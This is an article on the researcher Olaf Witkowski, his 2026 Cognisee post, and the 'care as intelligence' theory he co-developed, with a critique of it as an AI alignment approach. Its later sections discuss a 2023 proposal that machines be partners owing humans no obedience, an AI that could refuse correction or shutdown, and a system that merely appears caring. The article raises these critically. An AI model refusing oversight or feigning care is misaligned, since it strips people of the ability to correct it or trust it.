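His move from vice president to president is harder to date. He is listed as vice president in the PhilPeople and Sony CSL biographies, from 2021 or later, and as current president on Lux Capital's page for the July 2023 podcast. If that page's description is as old as the episode, he became president between 2021 and mid-2023. The society's election notices don't narrow the range because they list the directors without their offices.

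### Cognisee and his posts in 2026

Witkowski's newest post is co-founder and chief scientist of Cognisee, a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. The company announced on 14 May 2026 that he had joined, after about a year of working with its chief executive, Ahmer Inam (Cognisee, 2026). According to the announcement, he also once held a research role at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, though neither PhilPeople nor Sony CSL mentions it.

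He leads research on what Cognisee calls Tacit Reasoners. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having written it down. An experienced nurse, for instance, may notice that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it. The company wants AI systems to learn from this kind of judgement without using much computing power. It also plans "Wisdom Vaults", which would store expertise and govern its use. In the long term, it hopes that many specialised systems will coordinate with each other and with people to form a collective superintelligence. Witkowski's work on swarms also involves the idea that a group can do what none of its members can do alone.

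A system would have to infer unwritten knowledge from what experts do, and an expert's choices may fit several explanations. Cognisee also wants people to be able to withdraw consent for the use of their knowledge. This is straightforward for a stored document but much harder for a trained neural network, which spreads what it learns across many connections. The company's announcements describe aims and planned pilot projects but no test results, so it is too early to judge whether it can solve these problems.

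Four days after the announcement, Cognisee opened Superintelligence for Humanity, an invitation-only meeting that Witkowski convened at Harvard and the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. According to Cognisee (2026), some participants thought AI mainly needs better connections to scientists and communities who could already use it. Others thought it still lacks the essential ability to keep learning after training. The company planned a short report, a joint article and trials in areas such as passing on clinical skills.

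Witkowski's current role at Cross Labs is less clear. The website for the ALIFE conference in October 2025 lists him as director of Cross Labs. Cognisee's statement of 1 June 2026 calls him its "founding director", which could describe a current or a former post. An undated Better Societies page lists him as a research scientist at Cross Labs and president of ISAL. The May announcement also calls him president. No dated source from the second half of 2026 confirms that he still holds any of these posts.

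## Care as a measure of intelligence, and his views on AI

Witkowski has helped develop a theory that measures an agent's intelligence by how much it can care about. He and four colleagues set it out in two papers, published in 2022 and 2023. The theory combines biology, Buddhism and computer science, and they hope it will help people design AI systems and decide how to treat them.

### The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves

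Four of the five authors worked together at the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves in Kathmandu, which explores how Buddhism and AI can inform each other. According to Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*, the center's director is Thomas Doctor, who teaches at the institute and translates Buddhist scriptures. Witkowski and Elizaveta Solomonova, then a postdoctoral fellow in psychiatry at McGill University, were its lead research scientists. Bill Duane, a former engineering executive and "Superintendent of Well-Being" at Google, was responsible for strategy. The fifth author, Michael Levin, is a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies. He also helped create xenobots, tiny living machines made of frog skin cells.

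The grant for the project ran from March 2020 to August 2022, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*. That title refers to the Buddhist doctrine of no-self, which holds that things exist through their relations to other things and have no lasting essence. The team planned a handbook pairing Buddhist concepts with practical problems in AI. The team later published *Insights*, a collection of short essays in English and Tibetan that explain new science to religious leaders.

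### Stress, care and intelligence

The theory first appeared in the journal *Entropy*. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, start from the idea that every intelligent system pursues goals and can still reach them when circumstances change. They then define three terms:

- **Stress** is the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state.
- **Care** is concern for relieving stress, whether the agent's own or another's.
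- **Intelligence** is the degree to which an agent can identify stress and seek relief from it.

If a person's temperature falls to 35°C and their body works to bring it back to 37°C, the two-degree gap is stress and the effort to close it is care. Shivering is one way to close the gap. Someone who can also light a fire, or buy a coat in September because winter is coming, has more intelligence in this sense. Doctor and colleagues consider "stress" a good translation of *duḥkha*, the Sanskrit word for the dissatisfaction that Buddhists see throughout life.

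They compare stress to the loss function in machine learning, which measures how far a system's output is from the correct one. If a network gives a 70% chance that a picture of a cat shows a cat, training adjusts the network to raise that figure. The comparison is loose because a living body has to keep reducing its stress to survive, while a neural network normally uses its loss only during training and can label pictures afterwards without calculating it.

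### The cognitive light cone

In physics, a light cone contains all the events that light from a given place and moment could reach, and all those whose light could have reached it. Levin had earlier adapted the idea to minds. An agent's cognitive light cone is the largest reach in space and time of the goals it can pursue. A bacterium tries to manage the local sugar level, with a little memory and prediction. A dog's goals reach further, but it probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can work towards goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes. The scale is appealing because it doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so one could place an octopus, a robot and a xenobot on it.

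Doctor and colleagues distinguish this care cone from a physical cone, which contains the states an agent could reach. In their chess example, a player who has lost both rooks may still hope for a checkmate that needs two, so that position is inside the care cone but outside the physical one. A winning line twenty moves deep may be reachable but outside the care cone, because the player can't see that far ahead.

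The second case shows a weakness in the theory. The player who misses the winning line cares about winning as much as anyone but lacks foresight. The paper also suggests that a perfect player, who sees every possibility, would have an unlimited care cone. Here "care" means something close to "knowledge", which makes it easier to conclude that care and intelligence grow together.

### Cells that share a self

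The paper's best biological example is the gap junction, a channel that connects the insides of two neighbouring cells. In most signalling, one cell releases a chemical and another detects it from outside, so the second cell can treat the signal as coming from elsewhere. A molecule that passes through a gap junction carries no sign that it came from another cell. If an injury causes a calcium surge in one cell and the calcium spreads to its neighbours, they can't distinguish that cell's injury from their own.

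Connected cells therefore cooperate without becoming less selfish, because the self they serve has grown, and its goals have grown with it. A single cell's goal is to become two cells, while a connected group can build a hand with the right number of fingers, a goal no single cell can represent. Doctor and colleagues interpret cancer as the reverse of this process, in which cells that lose their connections may return to the goals of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their environment.

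### The bodhisattva vow

In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who vows to achieve awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues see the vow as a design principle for AI. Most agents have particular goals, but a bodhisattva also aims to expand their own goals. The researchers expect this to start an endless loop in which wider care requires more intelligence, and more intelligence reveals more problems to care about. More intelligence never ends stress, so the vow includes gladly accepting endless work.

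According to the paper, a person's care cone becomes infinite as soon as they take the bodhisattva vow. But if care translates directly into intelligence, anyone could become infinitely intelligent by taking it. The authors avoid this conclusion in part by drawing the new bodhisattva with an infinite care cone but an ordinary human physical cone. Elsewhere they define practical concern as being "willing and able" to spend energy on something, and a vow supplies only the willingness. They also write that goals cease to exist if a care cone extends over every possible state, which is hard to reconcile with a bodhisattva who has infinite care and infinite goals. The vow makes more sense as a direction for growth than as a measure of the care a person already has.

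### What we owe to unfamiliar beings

Doctor and colleagues expect engineers to create many beings that combine living tissue, machinery and software. They ask the reader to imagine a spouse who receives an artificial kidney, then several more artificial organs, then an artificial part of the brain, and eventually a whole artificial brain that works as the old one did. It is hard to say which replacement would end our duties to this person. They conclude that moral duty can't depend on what a being is made of or how it came to exist, and suggest looking at how much care the being can show for others now or could come to show.

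The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A newborn baby cares about very little, and the phrase "latent potential" seems meant to cover such cases. It does not cover an adult animal with a narrow range of concern, which can still be in severe pain. Many philosophers would base our duties to such an animal on its capacity to suffer. The bodhisattva vow is closer to their view, since it covers all sentient beings, however much they care about others.

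### Technology as a partner

The same five authors extended the theory in *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (*Biosystems*, 2023). They call its central process the SCI loop, for stress, care and intelligence. An agent perceives a mismatch between what is and what should be, cares about relieving it, and finds ways to do so. Its new abilities and surroundings then produce new mismatches. Only the loop makes the agent an individual, so two loops that exchange stress can partly merge.

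The 2022 paper describes how one system could signal its stress and a second could respond in a way that reduces it. The two need a shared protocol, or the response will not help. When someone gives an AI system an instruction, some of the person's stress passes to the system, and an error message can send some of it back. Witkowski's evolved swarms also depended on simple signals, though their agents had no goal of helping each other.

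The 2023 paper concludes from this that technology is a partner of humans and not a mere tool. It recommends integration and mutual respect as the default, with neither side subservient to the other. The recommendation depends on whether a machine has a loop of its own. The paper builds on autopoiesis, a concept introduced by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for the process by which a system, such as a living cell, continually produces and maintains itself. Today's AI systems rely on people for electricity, repairs and most of their goals. Doctor and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in 2022 and suggested treating the machine and its maintainers as one system. But being part of such a system does not by itself make a machine more than a tool, since a hammer also forms one system with the carpenter who uses it.

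Future machines might be different. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that AI can be conscious, partly because it is not autopoietic, meaning that it does not produce and maintain itself. Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that engineers could build a minimally autopoietic system from standard AI. But self-maintenance alone would not show that people should give up control. Much work on AI safety depends on people being able to correct a system or shut it down, and a partner that owes no obedience could refuse to allow either.

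### Would a caring AI be safe?

Doctor and colleagues argue that an agent can come to care for others just by using the sensors that monitor its own condition to monitor theirs too. An AI built this way would treat human distress much as it treats its own.

However, information about someone's distress can serve any purpose. A con artist watches a victim closely and knows exactly what they fear. The difference is easier to see in a simple formula:

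what the agent tries to reduce = its own stress + *w* × others' stress

Outward-facing sensors measure others' stress, but they do not set *w*. The agent wants to help if *w* is positive, is indifferent if it is zero, and is cruel if it is negative. The paper assumes a positive value when it describes agents that make relieving others' stress a goal. But it gives no method for getting a system to have such a goal and keep it, which is largely what AI alignment consists of.

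Doctor and colleagues answer that benevolent goals are larger than selfish or malicious ones. They compare the bodhisattva with three other figures. Someone who vows only to know everything has no drive to change anything and may become passive. Someone who vows to subjugate everyone for their own pleasure has a grand ambition, but it consists of a few predictable wants. The hardest case is Māra, the Buddhist devil, who wants nothing for himself and works to prevent every being from awakening. His concern is as wide as a bodhisattva's, but they reply that he only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less measuring and changing than endless transformation does.

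I doubt that this reply works. Preserving a situation can be very demanding when others are trying to change it, as it is for censors. Māra would have to understand each new route to awakening to block it. Even if benevolence required the most intelligence, a very intelligent system could still be malicious. The paper's own example of a mind that pursues knowledge without care suggests that a system can be intelligent without being benevolent.

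*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), a paper on AI and caregiving, makes a related objection to care in general. It points out that drug cartels care about their operations as much as medical charities do. Care is morally neutral, so people also have to reflect on what they care about. The paper also discusses the danger that powerful AI could spoil people and make them passive. This is a serious problem for any system that aims to relieve stress, because learning a language or raising a child involves a great deal of it.

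A well-meaning AI would also need to know each being's optimal state and what to do when those states conflict. On the light cone scale, bacteria have stress too, so a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic relieves the patient's stress while harming billions of bacteria. Nearly everyone would approve, but the theory has no rule for weighing the patient's stress against the bacteria's. Lowering expectations can also reduce stress, so it might be easier for an AI to persuade people to want less than to give them what they want.

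Care is also hard to measure. Doctor and colleagues recommend that people gauge each being's "possible radius of compassion" and create only beings with a large one, but they do not provide a unit or a test. One could block a system's usual way of helping someone and see how much effort it spends finding another, which would fit their emphasis on energy and persistence. But a system whose goal was to appear caring would also pass.

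### Levin's later view

Levin has since written separately about alignment in *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, where he argues that AI can't simply align with "human values" because societies disagree about them. Some cultures, for example, explicitly reject individual agency and free inquiry. He is not a relativist about this, but thinks people will have to choose particular values and make the choice explicit. The same problem applies to the care papers, because what a society thinks relieves stress depends on its idea of a good life.

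Levin's second argument is more controversial. He thinks engineers only partly make minds, by building physical systems through which minds enter the world with motivations nobody designed. He cites experiments in which simple sorting algorithms showed unexpected abilities. On this view, a language model's text might reveal little about whatever mind the model has. A simpler explanation for the sorting results is that simple rules often have consequences nobody foresaw, as with the gliders in the Game of Life.

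If Levin is right, though, the 2022 advice to create only compassionate beings becomes much harder to follow. Levin was encouraged that the first major new ability his group found in anthrobots, another kind of living machine, was healing. But he accepts that other abilities may be less benign. He also warns that trying to change an AI may change us, as close relationships do.

### Contemplative AI

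The most direct attempt to apply these ideas to current AI came from a different group, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, proposes building four Buddhist principles into AI. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning, emptiness means holding goals and beliefs loosely, and non-duality means not drawing a sharp line between self and others. The fourth, boundless care, builds on the 2022 paper, which they cite throughout for the claim that wider care also widens intelligence. They thank Doctor for comments on their drafts.

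Laukkonen and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: designing the principles into a system's architecture, writing them into a list of rules that the system uses to criticise its own answers, or rewarding them in its step-by-step reasoning. They tested a simpler method, adding contemplative instructions to the prompt. Using 100 prompts from AILuminate, a collection of requests designed to draw harmful answers, they compared ordinary prompting of OpenAI's GPT-4o with six versions of these instructions, including one about boundless care and one combining the principles. Another language model scored each answer on seven criteria. Most of the six versions did significantly better than ordinary prompting (p < 0.05), and the combined version did consistently well across types of harm, especially self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech.

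This shows that the instructions helped, but not that Buddhism was the reason. The experiment compared them with an unmodified prompt, and a plain reminder to consider possible harm might have worked equally well. A language model acting as judge may also favour answers with a compassionate tone. Most importantly, the instructions did not change the model's goals. The researchers call the experiment a pilot and hope to move from prompts to changes inside the system. They also warn of "carewashing", in which companies advertise an AI as compassionate without making it so.

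Other papers mention the 2022 paper more briefly. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) cites it in proposing simulated agents that can decay and die. These agents would seek empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what they later experience. As a result, they might come to care for themselves and others, but they might also come to control others, since that too increases an agent's influence. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI for human flourishing, lists the 2022 paper among its references.

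David Dalrymple, a prominent AI safety researcher known as davidad, has also become interested in the bodhisattva. He led the British government's Safeguarded AI programme and strongly advocated mathematical guarantees of safety. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, he now promotes the "Bodhisattva as an Alignment Target". This idea is strikingly similar to the care papers, but the similarity is not evidence that he took it from them.

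### Witkowski's own remarks on AI

Witkowski spoke more informally about AI in his July 2023 interview with Lux Capital. He described ALife as many different next steps for AI. He said the popularity of language models had made his field easier to explain, because he could start from something everyone knew. He also said that there is "no such thing as intelligence", only separate abilities such as representing symbols and learning. This view is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the care papers, which place every agent on a single scale.

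Witkowski argued that people with smartphones are already hybrid beings, partly merged with machines. He asked whether breaking someone's phone amounts to hurting their body, and noted that the owner may feel something like real pain. As people replace more of their body parts with prosthetics, their senses and surroundings will change. He regarded the ethics of robots as the far end of this range from human to machine. However, he was cautious about attributing minds to machines, and extended Arbesman's warning about seeing life everywhere to intelligence and consciousness.

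When discussing cooperation, Witkowski wondered why creatures care for each other at all, and thought simulations could help answer this. In some of them, one creature first eats another or combines with it, and the two later begin to help each other. Separate branches of the evolutionary tree then join, as they did when simple cells merged into more complex ones. He also gave a practical example from the pandemic, when his lab simulated whether it was better for people to stay at home for a week and then go out once, or to spread out their trips.

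Asked about ethics, he said that advanced technologies seemed very close, but "I don't think they're as close as some people say". He added that people could see how automation might happen within a few years. He gave no dates and did not say exactly which technologies he meant, so his claim can't be checked. AI has advanced very quickly since, and his caution now looks dated. By 2025, Laukkonen and colleagues already described AI as approaching, and possibly exceeding, human performance on many benchmarks. His complaint that algorithms stop learning seems less dated, since some participants at the Cognisee meeting in May 2026 still made a similar one.

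His public position since then must be inferred mostly from his work. PhilPeople lists his research interests at Cross Labs as artificial life and "Trustworthy AI". Cognisee's plan for a collective superintelligence resembles the partnership he and his co-authors recommended in 2023, but it gives people more authority by emphasizing consent.
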